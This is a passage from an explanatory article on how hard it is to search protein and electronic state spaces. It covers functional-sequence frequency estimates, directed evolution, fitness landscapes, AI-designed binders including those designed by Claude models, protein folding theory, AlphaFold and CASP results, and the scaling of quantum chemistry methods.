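Szostak told ASBMB Today that such proteins were "on the order of one in 10^11" sequences. Four in 6 trillion is one in 1.5 × 10^12, so his higher figure presumably allows for binders that the selection lost. The standard for counting a protein as functional was also modest. *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein* describes a protein descended from this experiment that stays folded and dissolved only when surrounded by plenty of free ATP.

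In 2004, Douglas Axe arrived at a far smaller frequency, starting from a protein that already worked. He used a weakened version of a 153-residue section of the enzyme TEM-1, which differed from the natural section at 22 per cent of its positions. Bacteria with this version survived a low dose of ampicillin at 25 °C, but the enzyme stopped working at higher temperatures. He then randomised four clusters of ten positions, one at a time, allowing only amino acids that kept the original pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling positions.

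In two of the clusters, about 3 in 10,000 variants still worked. In another, 1 in 100,000 did. The last cluster produced no working variants, which put its rate below about 2 in 100,000. On average, the protein therefore tolerated a random permitted amino acid at any one position with a probability of 0.38. For the whole section, this gives

0.38^153 ≈ 10^-64.

Small differences in the inputs greatly change the result of this calculation. If every position were as tolerant as those in the two most tolerant clusters, the result would be about 10^-54. Using the rate of 1 in 100,000 would give about 3 × 10^-77.

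The 10^-64 figure covers only sequences with the right pattern. Axe combined it with estimates of how common suitable patterns are and how many folds could do a given job. His best-known number is the result: about one in 10^77 sequences of this size performs a specific function using any fold. For the TEM-1 fold alone, Panda's Thumb multiplies 10^-64 by Axe's estimate that one sequence in 10^33 has the TEM-1 pattern, which gives one in 10^97.

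Advocates of intelligent design cite the figure of 10^77 as evidence that evolution could not have found working enzymes. The post disputes this, mainly on the grounds that Axe had weakened the enzyme beforehand, so changes that natural TEM-1 would survive disabled his version. That is a good reason not to apply his number to natural enzymes, but Axe chose a weak enzyme deliberately, to learn what minimal function requires.

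Averaging the two measurements would make no sense because they measure different things. Keefe and Szostak sampled random sequences and counted those that stuck to a small molecule. Axe altered one weak enzyme and extrapolated to proteins about twice as long that carry out a chemical reaction well enough to keep bacteria alive. The ordinary mean of the two frequencies is 5 × 10^-12, which is half of Keefe and Szostak's figure, and the geometric mean is 10^-44, which doesn't match any protein that anyone has studied. Results differ widely even among proteins of similar length. The post gives one in 10^63 for lambda repressor, which has 92 residues, and one in 10^24 for chorismate mutase.

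One in 10^77 happens to be about the chance of guessing a 256-bit key on one try. But a search for something rare resembles guessing a key only if finding one working candidate doesn't help find others.

### Directed evolution

Protein engineers have relied for decades on the fact that sequences similar to a working one tend to work too. In directed evolution, they make many randomly mutated copies of a gene, test the resulting proteins and use the best one as the parent of the next round. A protein of 100 residues has 100 × 19 = 1,900 neighbours that differ in one amino acid, about 1.8 million that differ in two and 1.1 billion that differ in three. Testing all 1,900 one-amino-acid changes in each of ten rounds takes 19,000 tests. The method works as long as some neighbour is better than the parent and the test is sensitive enough to detect the improvement.

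Sometimes there is no activity to detect in the first round. In 2010, the companies Codexis and Merck reported an enzyme for manufacturing the diabetes drug sitagliptin. Their starting enzyme had no measurable activity on the molecule they needed to convert, because its pocket was too small. They first improved the enzyme on a shortened version of that molecule, then enlarged the pocket, and then evolved the enzyme on the full molecule. The shortened molecule let them detect partial progress, like a click on the combination lock. The final enzyme had 27 changes.

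### A measured landscape

Whether small steps lead to good proteins or to dead ends depends on the landscape. Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues mapped almost all of a small one in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023). They studied dihydrofolate reductase, an enzyme that *E. coli* needs to grow and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. Some changes to the enzyme's gene make the bacteria resistant to the drug.

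Researchers edited nine DNA letters that encode three neighbouring amino acids in an enzyme's pocket. Four possible letters at each of nine places give 4^9 = 262,144 variants. The researchers grew the variants together with the antibiotic trimethoprim and sequenced the population before and after to see which had become more common. This gave the fitness, or relative growth, of 261,382 variants. The enzyme did not work in 93 per cent of them.

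The landscape has 514 peaks, which are variants that grow faster than all 27 of their one-letter neighbours. Of these peaks, 408 are worse than the natural enzyme, while 74 are high peaks, which give at least a hundred times the natural enzyme's resistance. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million searches that started from random points and accepted only improvements. Although most peaks are poor, 76.5 per cent of the searches reached a high peak, after 5.6 steps on average. In a more realistic simulation with competing strains, the share was 73.1 per cent.

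The low peaks are numerous but hard to reach. A typical low peak can be reached by an uphill path from only 28 variants, while a typical high peak can be reached from 69 per cent of the landscape. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to Peak Fitness* (2023) compares the high peaks to Mount Fuji, with its wide slopes, rather than the Matterhorn. The high peaks are easy to reach partly because nearly all working variants have aspartate or glutamate at the middle position. These two amino acids are chemically similar and have similar DNA codes, so the high peaks share most of their slopes.

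The success rate applies only to the 135,178 variants that form a connected landscape. Almost all the others are nonfunctional and have only nonfunctional neighbours, so a search starting from one of them would have nothing to indicate which mutation to try next. The map also covers just three positions in one enzyme. A whole protein could have regions that are easier or harder to search, but nobody can measure all 10^130 variants to check.

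### Interactions between mutations

If changes were independent, as in an NK landscape with K = 0, an engineer could test the 1,900 single changes to a 100-residue protein and combine the best one at each position. Real changes interact, which biologists call epistasis. For example, two changes might help together but harm the protein separately, because a larger amino acid doesn't fit unless its neighbour becomes smaller, and the smaller neighbour alone leaves a gap that weakens the protein.

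Papkou and colleagues found this pattern in 12.5 per cent of mutation pairs. Such interactions are necessary for a landscape to have more than one peak. The enzyme's landscape has about as many peaks as the most rugged NK landscapes but is much easier to climb, so the number of peaks is a poor predictor of how hard a search will be.

Interactions can involve more than two positions. *High-Order Epistasis in Catalytic Power of Dihydrofolate Reductase* (Tamer, Gaszek and colleagues, 2019) traced ruggedness in the same enzyme to such interactions. In the 2023 data, however, interactions among at most three DNA letters explain 93 per cent of the variation in fitness. This regularity lets a model predict the fitness of untested variants. According to the review *How far can you go?*, data on 1,400 of the working variants, or about 8 per cent, are enough to reach 90 per cent of the achievable predictive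 power.

### Designing a binder with neural networks

Directed evolution needs a protein to start from, but newer methods design proteins from scratch by using what neural networks have learned from known sequences and structures. A protein language model, for example, learns to predict hidden amino acids in millions of natural sequences. It then assigns high probabilities to sequences that resemble those evolution has kept, so designers can use it to propose sequences or reject implausible ones.

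Most recent designs are binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target and might block it as an antibody does. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, used public design programs to design binders for 16 targets. The models followed a 16,000-word protocol written by experts but made every design decision themselves.

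In each search, researchers first chose a patch on the target's surface. A program such as RFdiffusion then generated a backbone, the path of the chain without its side groups. The program starts with random coordinates and removes the noise in small steps until they form a plausible chain against the target. Another network, usually a version of ProteinMPNN, chose amino acids likely to fold into that shape. Using only the sequences of the design and target, structure predictors then predicted how the two would fit together.

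Designs passed this stage if the predictors gave high confidence scores to the contact between the two proteins, with a small bonus if the predicted fit matched the intended one. The Claude models improved many of the best designs by repeatedly changing them and rerunning the predictions, then submitted 30 per target. Two contract laboratories made the proteins and measured whether they bound. Most rejections therefore happened on the computer, and the laboratories tested only 1,320 designs for the 15 targets that gave usable results.

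Of the designs tested, 354 (27 per cent) bound their targets, and 194 had a dissociation constant below 100 nanomolar. This constant is the concentration at which half the binding sites are occupied, so a lower value means tighter binding. For 14 of the 15 targets, at least one design bound. Many binders were variants of one another, but counting only the best-ranked sequence from each backbone lowers the rate only to 25 per cent.

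The filter was better at comparing designs for the same target than designs for different targets. Among each target's top-ranked designs, 49 per cent bound. But none of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein bound to it, while 54 of the 90 designs for VEGF-A, a growth factor for blood vessels, did. The median score for the maltose-binding protein designs was only slightly lower. As in docking, designs with high scores still have to be tested. *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, which re-analysed 3,766 tested designs, also found that the accuracy of such scores varies by target.

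### Developers' results and outside tests

Anthropic's hit rate comes from its own report, though the laboratories did not know which model had produced each design. One of the laboratories, Adaptyv Bio, had also run open competitions or hackathons for six of the targets, and these provide an outside comparison.

| Target | Competition designs that bound | Claude designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
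| TREM2, an immune receptor | 36 of 94 (38%) | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| RBX1, part of a protein-disposal enzyme | 9 of 245 (4%) | 28 of 90 (31%) |
| Nipah virus glycoprotein | 69 of 666 (10%) | 19 of 90 (21%) |
| Latent GDF-8, a muscle-growth regulator | 6 of 100 (6%) | 14 of 60 (23%) |
| EGFR, a cancer target | 20 of 284 (7%) | 10 of 90 (11%) |
| 15-PGDH, an enzyme | 1 of 106 (1%) | 1 of 30 (3%) |

Across the six competitions, 9 per cent of designs bound. The comparison somewhat favours Claude, because the models could read the results of four of the competitions. The last two differences in the table could be due to chance. Shanehsazzadeh also counts 391 binders among 3,532 designs from the re-analysed collection, or 11 per cent. Across many groups, then, about one in ten designs bound, although some came from older methods.

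Developers usually report higher success rates. *One shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports 10 to 100 per cent, depending on the target. *Latent-X* (2025) reports 10 to 64 per cent for small proteins, with 30 to 100 designs tested per target, and *PXDesign* reports 17 to 82 per cent on six of seven targets.

Success rates fell sharply in a much larger test. In *Latent Generative Search unlocks de novo Design of Untapped Biomolecular Interactions*, Didi, Reidenbach and colleagues (2026) screened over a million designs against 127 targets, mostly to compare NVIDIA's model Proteina-Complexa with its rivals. On the 75 targets where any method succeeded, 630 of 25,707 Proteina-Complexa designs (2.5 per cent) bound only the intended target, compared with 257 of 20,511 BindCraft designs (1.3 per cent). But Didi and colleagues also report a smaller campaign against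 one growth-factor receptor, in which 63.5 per cent of Proteina-Complexa's designs bound.

The large screen tested designs in a pool rather than one by one, so it may have missed binders that individual tests would detect. The targets and the amount of filtering also differed. NVIDIA ran this comparison, and its own model came first, so the ranking isn't independent.

Laboratories can also disagree about the same protein. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, the two that tested Claude's designs, agreed on 89 per cent of those they both measured. Tamarind Bio's *How validated are de novo binders really?* reports that the developers of the Boltz models found similar disagreements. Ganti's *a note on de novo binder design model evaluation* summarises the developers' explanation that fitting a standard curve to an ambiguous signal can produce a misleading affinity. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues,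 2026) notes that computer scores are also hard to compare, because studies use different evaluation procedures.

Despite these problems, protein design still finds binders far more often than random search does. Wilson, Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *The use of mRNA display to select high-affinity protein-binding peptides*, screened about 10^13 random peptides and found 20 different binders to the protein streptavidin, or one in 5 × 10^11. Even the 2.5 per cent success rate for design is about ten billion times higher. But the saving in laboratory work is far smaller, because a library screen handles trillions of molecules in one mixture, while most design campaigns handle each protein separately.

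### How far designs depart from known proteins

The new sequences are unlike known ones. Shanehsazzadeh compared 1,315 of Claude's designs with every chain in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures. For 98 per cent of the designs, no chain matched at 30 per cent identity or more, and the closest match to any design was 56 per cent identical.

Their shapes are less original, and more than 90 per cent were built entirely from helices, which are the easiest shapes to design. Of the all-helix designs, 28 per cent bound, compared with 13 per cent of the rest. In an informal test described in *Taking the Mask Off*, auralie used the program BoltzGen to generate 200 binders for the cancer target PD-L1. All of them fell into one group of similar shapes, and their average similarity to the nearest known structure was 0.946 on a scale where 1 is identical. The networks find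 new sequences mostly by staying near known shapes, in a small part of the nominal space. They also do worse on unfamiliar targets. Only 3 of 90 Claude designs bound BBF-14, an artificial protein with no natural relatives.

### Enzymes

An enzyme must bind the reacting molecule, hold it in the right position, place a few chemical groups around it to within a fraction of an atom's width, and release the product. Losing one catalytic group may stop an enzyme from working altogether, whereas a protein that only has to bind can lose one contact and still do so. That is why so few of the dihydrofolate reductase variants worked without aspartate or glutamate at the middle position.

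Activity also depends on the exact reaction. *How far can you go?* describes an experiment that tested more than 7,000 variants of an amidase, a type of enzyme, on three molecules. The pattern of helpful changes was quite different for each molecule.

Designing enzymes from scratch has therefore had much lower success rates. In 2023, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington tested 7,648 designed luciferases, enzymes that produce light, and found three that worked. In 2025 the laboratory reported designed serine hydrolases, a class that includes the proteases in detergents. The best were about as efficient as an average natural enzyme, but the laboratory measured this on a test molecule that splits unusually easily.

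Designing a new version of a natural enzyme is easier than designing an enzyme for a new reaction, which has no natural examples to learn from. In 2023, Ali Madani's team wrote new versions of the enzyme lysozyme using a protein language model that had learned from thousands of natural ones. Some were as efficient as natural lysozymes, and one working version shared only 31 per cent of its sequence with any known protein.

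## How proteins fold without trying every shape

A designed protein is useful only if its chain folds into the right shape. Christian Anfinsen showed in the 1960s that a chain can fold correctly unaided. He unfolded the enzyme ribonuclease with chemicals, removed them, and found that the enzyme regained its shape and activity. For many small proteins, the amino acid sequence alone determines the shape.

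In 1969, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a protein would take far too long to fold if it searched its possible shapes at random. In the usual version of his argument, each of the 100 links in a chain can take three positions, so the chain has 3^100, or about 5 × 10^47, possible shapes. That is about a billion times the number of 128-bit keys. Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi calculate in *Levinthal's paradox* (1992) that a protein sampling 10^13 shapes a second would need 10^27 years to try them all. Real proteins fold in microseconds to minutes.

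According to *Protein Structure Prediction*, Levinthal thought that proteins fold along a definite pathway rather than searching at random. He thought that nearby amino acids quickly form stable local structures, which guide the rest of the chain along that pathway.

### A small bias at every link

Zwanzig and colleagues calculated how much bias a chain would need to fold in a realistic time. In their model, each link has one right position and two wrong ones, and a wrong position costs an extra energy U. Heat keeps the links moving independently of one another. A wrong link becomes right at a rate k₁, and a right link becomes wrong at a rate k₀. The ratio of the two rates is

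K = k₀/k₁ = 2e^(−U/kT),

where kT is the typical energy of thermal motion. The average time until all N links are right at once is approximately

(1 + K)^N / (N k₀).

Without an energy penalty, K is 2 and the numerator is Levinthal's 3^100. With a penalty of 2kT, K falls to 0.27 and the numerator falls to 1.27^100, or about 2.5 × 10^10. Zwanzig and colleagues set k₁ at 10^9 per second, which makes N k₀ about 2.7 × 10^10 per second, so the chain folds in about 0.9 seconds. The table gives the results for four energy penalties.

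| Energy cost of a wrong link | Chance that a link is right | (1 + K)^100 | Average folding time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 5 × 10^47 | 8 × 10^28 years |
| 1 kT | 0.58 | 9 × 10^23 | 400,000 years |
| 2 kT | 0.79 | 2.5 × 10^10 | 0.9 seconds |
| 3 kT | 0.91 | 13,000 | 1.5 microseconds |

(The first time is longer than 10^27 years because links in this model change more slowly than Levinthal's argument assumes.)

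An energy of 2kT is small, about a quarter of the energy of a hydrogen bond between two water molecules. It has such a large effect because the improvement multiplies over all 100 links, as it does with a better policy in a tree search. If correct links stayed correct, as in the lock whose dials click one by one, the chain would fold in about 5 nanoseconds.

The model assumes a bias towards the right position at every link without explaining where it comes from. In a real protein, the best position for one link often depends on distant parts of the chain. Zwanzig and colleagues offered the model only as an elementary answer to Levinthal. Rose, in *Protein folding*, considers that answer satisfactory.

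*Solution of Levinthal's Paradox and a Physical Theory of Protein Folding Times* (Ivankov and Finkelstein, 2020) reviews other work, including an argument that does not need a bias at each link. Suppose a folded region grows inside an unfolded chain. The energy it gains from new contacts roughly offsets the freedom of movement it loses, except at its surface, where contacts are missing. The surface of a compact region of N amino acids grows as N^(2/3), so the folding time grows roughly as e^(N^(2/3)). For N = 100, this factor is about 2 × 10^9. The exponent could be 0.5 to 1.5 times as large, but even the highest value gives a tiny fraction of 3^100.

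### Funnels and frustration

Chemists describe folding with an energy landscape, which gives each candidate shape an energy, and lower energies are better. In *Funnels, Pathways, and the Energy Landscape of Protein Folding*, Bryngelson, Onuchic and colleagues (1995) argue that a natural protein's landscape is more like a funnel than the landscape in Levinthal's argument, which they compare to a flat golf course with one hole. The funnel has bumps, but on average the energy falls as the chain gets closer to its native state, the shape it has when it works, so a partly folded chain tends to fold further.

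Most random sequences have no such funnel because their interactions conflict. Oily amino acids, for example, attract one another in water. When two come together, they pull their neighbours in the chain with them, which may force an oily amino acid against a water-loving one. Physicists call such conflicts frustration. In 1987, Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes proposed that evolution has selected sequences with few of these conflicts, an idea they called the principle of minimal frustration.

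Bryngelson and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy chains of 27 units on a cubic grid. Each unit is one of two types. Neighbouring units contribute an energy of −3 if they are the same type and −1 if they are different. The most compact shapes have 28 contacts.

In the best shape of the first chain, all 28 contacts are strong, for a total energy of −84. A shape with an energy of −78 shares 26 of those contacts, so a chain that reaches it has nearly finished folding. The best shape of the second chain has four weak contacts and an energy of −76. Another of its shapes has an energy of −72 but shares only nine contacts with the best one, so a chain caught there has to undo most of its structure to reach the best one. In simulations, the first chain folded well and the second did not.

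In *Energy Landscape of a Model Protein*, Miller and Wales removed the frustration from a model protein that tended to get stuck. The deep traps disappeared, and the energy landscape became a funnel.

### Random chains and the random energy model

The random energy model is the opposite extreme from a funnel. The physicist Bernard Derrida introduced it in 1980, and Bryngelson and Wolynes applied it to random chains. In this model, each of M shapes has an energy drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The search is therefore unstructured, as in the most rugged NK landscapes, and reaching the lowest energy takes about M/2 tests on average. Confirming the answer is harder than with a key, because a searcher can recognise the right key but must test all M shapes to be sure which has the lowest energy.

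The model also explains why a random chain would not settle into one shape. The lowest energy is about σ√(2 ln M) below the average, but the second lowest is typically only about σ/√(2 ln M) above the lowest. With 3^100 shapes, √(2 ln M) is about 15, so the lowest energy is about 15 standard deviations below the average, but a completely different shape is typically only a fifteenth of a standard deviation above that lowest energy. While the chain is warm enough to move freely, it moves among a huge number of shapes. As it cools, it gets stuck in one of many low-energy shapes, probably not the lowest. An evolved protein avoids this because its native state has much lower energy than any unrelated shape, so that state becomes stable while the chain can still move.

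In real random chains, similar shapes have similar energies because they share contacts. *Statistical mechanics of a correlated energy landscape model for protein folding funnels* adds these correlations to the model. Some short random chains can also fold quickly by chance. In 1994, Andrej Šali, Eugene Shakhnovich and Martin Karplus simulated 200 toy chains of 27 units with random interactions, and about 30 reached their lowest-energy shape quickly. In those chains, the lowest energy was well below that of the other compact shapes.

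The chains that folded successfully still did some random searching. Each first collapsed into a loose ball, which reduced about 10^16 possible shapes to about 10^10. It then changed shape at random until it reached one of about 1,000 shapes from which it could finish folding quickly. Because any of those shapes would do, the random stage took about 10^7 trials. Folding an evolved protein is not like guessing a random key, though folding a long random chain with many conflicting interactions could be close to it.

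### Evidence from real proteins and simulations

If nearby parts of the chain guide folding, proteins whose contacts are mostly between nearby amino acids should fold faster. In 1998, Kevin Plaxco, Kim Simons and David Baker tested this on a set of small proteins using a measure called relative contact order, which is the average distance along the chain between amino acids that touch in the native state, divided by the chain's length. Proteins with lower relative contact order folded considerably faster.

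They found no significant relation between folding rate and chain length, although each extra link triples Levinthal's count. In larger collections of proteins, longer chains do tend to fold more slowly, but by far less than a factor of three per link.

Computer simulations can follow a protein as it folds. In 2011, Kresten Lindorff-Larsen and colleagues at D. E. Shaw Research simulated every atom of twelve small proteins and the water around them. They used the same rules for the forces between atoms for all twelve proteins and included no information about the native states. The chains repeatedly folded into shapes that matched the experimental structures.

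The simulations covered between 100 microseconds and a millisecond of a protein's movement. At 2.5 femtoseconds per step, a millisecond takes 4 × 10^11 steps. The largest protein had 80 amino acids, so it had about 5 × 10^37 possible shapes by Levinthal's count.

In most of the twelve proteins, the parts of the structure formed in roughly the same order each time. This resembles Levinthal's pathways more than the account in *The Levinthal paradox* (Karplus, 1997), in which a general bias towards the native state allows many routes. However, the team had chosen proteins that fold unusually fast, so larger proteins could behave differently.

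### Why evolution need not solve the hardest cases

Finding the lowest energy is hard even in simple models. In Ken Dill's HP model, a chain of oily (H) and water-loving (P) units lies on a grid, and every contact between two H units that are not neighbours along the chain lowers the energy by 1. Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved in 1998 that finding the lowest energy on a cubic grid is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. They translated an NP-complete packing problem into the model. Given items of different sizes and a set of boxes, they built a chain whose H units can form a perfect cube only if the items fit.

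Like all such results, this one concerns the worst case. Bryngelson and colleagues point out that some sequences must then be unable to reach their lowest energy in a reasonable time, in a computer or in a cell. To reconcile this with natural proteins, they suggest that either evolution selected sequences that can reach the minimum, or the native state is not the minimum.

Both probably happen. A mutation that stops an essential protein from folding usually harms the organism, so natural selection tends to remove it. The sequences that remain are a small and unusual sample, so we can infer little about them from a theorem about all sequences.

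A protein's native state, its working shape, is not always its most stable one. Alpha-lytic protease, a bacterial enzyme that cuts up other proteins, is less stable folded than unfolded. It would take about 1,800 years to fold alone, but the bacterium makes it with a helper segment that speeds up folding roughly a billion times. The enzyme then destroys the helper, and a high energy barrier keeps the enzyme folded for months. When many copies of a protein crowd together, their most stable arrangement may be a fibre called amyloid, which is found in Alzheimer's disease. Other proteins keep their working shapes because they form these fibres slowly.

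### Predicting structure from related sequences

Predicting a protein's structure is a different task from folding. A prediction has to give only the final coordinates, not the path the chain takes to reach them. It can also use information that is unavailable to the chain, such as the structures of other proteins.

AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, starts by searching databases for sequences related to the target. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains that AlphaFold compares these sequences in a multiple sequence alignment, a table with one protein per row and matching positions in the same column. If position 20 holds a small amino acid in the relatives where position 75 holds a large one, and a large one where position 75 holds a small one, the two positions probably touch, because when two positions touch, a change at one requires a compensating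 change at the other. A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of positions, and knowing which pairs touch reveals much of the shape.

In AlphaFold 2, which appeared in 2020, a neural network repeatedly updates both the alignment and a second table that describes every pair of positions. It compares pairs in groups of three, because the distances between three points must be consistent. The last part of the network turns the pair table into coordinates, and the program feeds the result back through the network several times. The network learned to do this from experimental structures. Biologists had determined roughly 170,000 of these, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*.

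The alignment gives AlphaFold the results of a search that evolution has already done. Each related sequence is a variant that folded well enough for its organism to survive. In 2022, James Roney and Sergey Ovchinnikov gave AlphaFold candidate structures but no related sequences, and found that its confidence scores were good at distinguishing accurate candidates from poor ones. They concluded that the network has learned an approximate energy function and needs the alignment mainly to find the right region of the energy landscape.

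### Accuracy in blind tests

Every two years, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) asks research groups to predict protein structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published. One of its scores, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and averages the percentages of amino acids predicted to within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (tenths of a nanometre) of their measured positions.

*Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median of the best scores for single proteins in the 2024 round was above 90. Scores have hardly risen since 2022, probably because the remaining differences are about as large as the errors in the experiments. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found no target whose overall fold the predictors had missed. Large proteins were the hardest.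 Of the 21 structures or parts of structures with a best score below 90, 18 came from targets of at least 500 amino acids.

Predictions of how several proteins fit together are less accurate than predictions of a single protein's shape, and those for antibodies are among the worst. The group that did best on antibodies and similar molecules still did poorly on three of eight targets. An antibody and the molecule it binds come from different organisms and do not evolve together over millions of years, so an alignment of their sequences contains no compensating changes between them.

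Generating more candidates has limited benefit. In 2024, organisers gave the groups about 8,000 AlphaFold models for each of many targets, but these generally did not improve the best results. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found that AlphaFold 3 predicted protein complexes slightly better than AlphaFold 2, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of models.

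Results from the 2026 round came out at the end of November. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一* that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin ranked first for single proteins and for antibody complexes. The team gathered more related sequences, ran several prediction programs and chose among their outputs. The article gives rankings but no scores, so it doesn't show how much accuracy improved.

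### Proteins with few known relatives

Because AlphaFold depends on earlier data, it should have trouble with orphan sequences, which have no known relatives. *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction* says that the recent success applies mainly to proteins with at least a distant relative of known structure, and advises caution with the rest. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that accuracy depended only slightly on the number of related sequences, but very few of the 2024 targets had only a few. CASP (2026) made such proteins a focus of its latest round.

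*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) measured the value of this information more directly by asking general-purpose AI agents to predict the 2024 targets without any specialised neural network. The best agent, Fable 5.2, had an average GDT_TS of 56.9 when it could search databases of sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. With the databases, agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on targets that had a closely related known structure, but scored less than half as high as it did where the search found no match.

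The agents also had trouble recognising good answers. Conventional energy calculations were barely better than guessing at choosing between two attempts by the same agent. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores were much more useful in the 2024 round. The model chosen by those scores was typically only about 0.02 worse, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the best of the thousands supplied.

RNA also folds, but biologists know far fewer RNA structures than protein structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that deep learning was no better than older methods at predicting RNA structures, and that both did very poorly without a related structure to copy. They consider the shortage of training data the most likely reason, though RNA may also be inherently harder to predict.

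### Proteins with several shapes or none

Many proteins switch between shapes as they work, and AlphaFold usually predicts only one of them. The 2024 round included ten targets, some of them RNA or DNA, that each had several distinct shapes. The assessors counted five partial successes, but a group accurately predicted a previously unknown shape in only one case. *Practical Outcomes* also lists predicting the effects of one or a few mutations as a remaining difficulty. A single mutation barely alters the alignment, so AlphaFold may predict almost the same structure even when the mutation prevents folding.

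About a third of the amino acids in human proteins lie in disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, at least until they bind to something. AlphaFold often gives these regions low confidence scores, which helps biologists recognise them. A more useful prediction would show how often the chain takes each shape. The 2024 round tested such predictions on two versions of a flexible six-residue linker from a bacterial protein. Groups could submit up to 1,000 shapes with a frequency for each, but none of the 35 submissions came close to matching both kinds of experimental data.

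## Quantum chemistry and exponentially large state spaces

The protein-folding simulations and the docking programs that screen drugs use approximate rules for the forces between atoms. The exact forces depend on the electrons, which obey quantum mechanics. Chemists usually want to find the electrons' lowest-energy state, called the ground state, because how its energy changes as the atoms move determines a molecule's shape and how fast it reacts.

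Each orbital holds at most one electron with spin up and one with spin down. An arrangement specifies which orbitals hold an electron of each spin. The ground state is a weighted sum of a vast number of these arrangements, most with negligible weights, and the task is to find the weights. The arrangements are therefore terms in a single answer, whereas the candidates in a key search are separate possible answers, only one of which is right.

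A searcher also gets feedback, because any trial set of weights gives an average energy at or above the true minimum (the variational principle). A program can adjust the weights a little and keep the changes that lower the energy, but it has no quick general test for whether it has reached the minimum.

### Counting electron arrangements

Suppose a molecule has m orbitals, N↑ electrons with spin up and N↓ with spin down. Electrons of each spin choose their orbitals independently, so the number of arrangements is

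C(m, N↑) × C(m, N↓),

where C(m, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from m. In the simplest standard description of propane, the three carbon atoms each contribute six electrons and five orbitals, and the eight hydrogen atoms contribute one of each. This makes 26 electrons in 23 orbitals. With 13 electrons of each spin, there are C(23, 13)² = 1,144,066², or about 1.3 × 10^12, arrangements. For 54 electrons in 54 orbitals, again with equal numbers of each spin, there are C(54, 27)², or about 4 × 10^30.

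The number of arrangements also depends on how many orbitals the chemist uses to describe the molecule. *Ab initio Calculations of Optical Properties of Clusters* (2016) gives about 10^12 arrangements for just two boron atoms, which have ten electrons in total, because it uses a larger set.

An exact solution requires finding the lowest eigenvalue of a matrix with one row and one column for every arrangement. A program can recalculate the matrix entries as it needs them, but a direct method still stores a weight for each arrangement. At eight bytes each, the weights take up about 10 terabytes for propane and 3 × 10^31 bytes for the 54-orbital case. Researchers at Fujitsu solved the propane case exactly in 2024. *Numerically Exact Configuration Interaction at Quadrillion-Determinant Scale* (2025) extended such calculations to about 10^15 arrangements. But adding one orbital and one electron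 nearly quadruples the number of arrangements, so being able to handle a thousand times as many allows only about five more orbitals.

### Locality and limited entanglement

Ten hydrogen molecules, each described with two orbitals, have 20 electrons that can occupy the 20 orbitals in 3.4 × 10^10 arrangements. If the molecules are far apart, each has its own ground state, which involves only four arrangements. The weight of any joint arrangement is the product of ten weights, one from each molecule, so 40 numbers describe the whole system.

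Electrons in a molecule repel one another, but each adjusts mostly to the electrons near it, and these correlations usually fade with distance. Entanglement measures the quantum correlation between two parts of a system. Physicists can write the system's state as a sum of D products, each combining a state of the left part with a state of the right part. If D is 1, the parts are not entangled. Each orbital has four possible states (empty, one electron of either spin, or both), so a random state of n orbitals split in half would need D of up to 4^(n/2). Most ground states can be approximated well with far fewer terms. Matthew Hastings proved in 2007 that, for chains with a gap between the lowest and next energy levels, the ground state's entanglement across a cut stays bounded however long the chain is. For molecules and materials in general, researchers often observe this locality but have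 no theorem that guarantees it.

### What the approximate methods assume

Density functional theory avoids the arrangements. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn proved in 1964 that the electron density, which depends on only three coordinates, determines the ground-state energy. Nobody knows a practical exact formula for the energy in terms of the density, so chemists use approximate functionals. Good ones typically have errors of a few kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) for ordinary reactions. They do worse on stretched bonds and metal clusters, where several arrangements have similar energies. The usual target, known as chemical accuracy, is 1 kcal/mol, because an error of that size changes a predicted reaction rate about fivefold at room temperature.

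Machine learning has improved the functionals. Microsoft's Skala, released in 2025, reached an error of about 1 kcal/mol for the energy needed to break small molecules into atoms. Microsoft trained it largely on coupled cluster calculations for small molecules of light elements, so its accuracy on those molecules is weak evidence that it would be accurate for iron clusters.

Coupled cluster theory starts from one arrangement and adds excitations, which move electrons into higher orbitals. It writes the state as e^T applied to the starting arrangement, where T contains excitations of one electron, two electrons and so on. Expanding the exponential gives a T²/2 term, which includes two separate pairs moving at once, so the method gets many four-electron excitations from two-electron ones without calculating each separately. A version called CCSD(T) calculates single and double excitations and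 estimates triples. With a large set of orbitals, its error for ordinary molecules is often about 1 kcal/mol. It can fail badly when no single arrangement is a good starting point, as when a nitrogen molecule's triple bond breaks.

Tensor networks limit entanglement directly. The most common one in chemistry, the density matrix renormalisation group (DMRG), puts the n orbitals in a row and allows at most D terms at each cut. It stores about 4nD² numbers instead of 4^n weights. For 76 orbitals and D = 1,000, that is 3 × 10^8 numbers instead of 6 × 10^45. The error shrinks as D grows, and chemists can reach 1 kcal/mol if their computers can handle a large enough D. The method suits long, thin molecules. In a wide sheet, a cut crosses many interacting neighbours, and the required D grows exponentially with the width.

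The table shows roughly how the computing time grows with the number of orbitals and electrons.

| Method | Growth in time | Effect of doubling the size |
|---|---|---|
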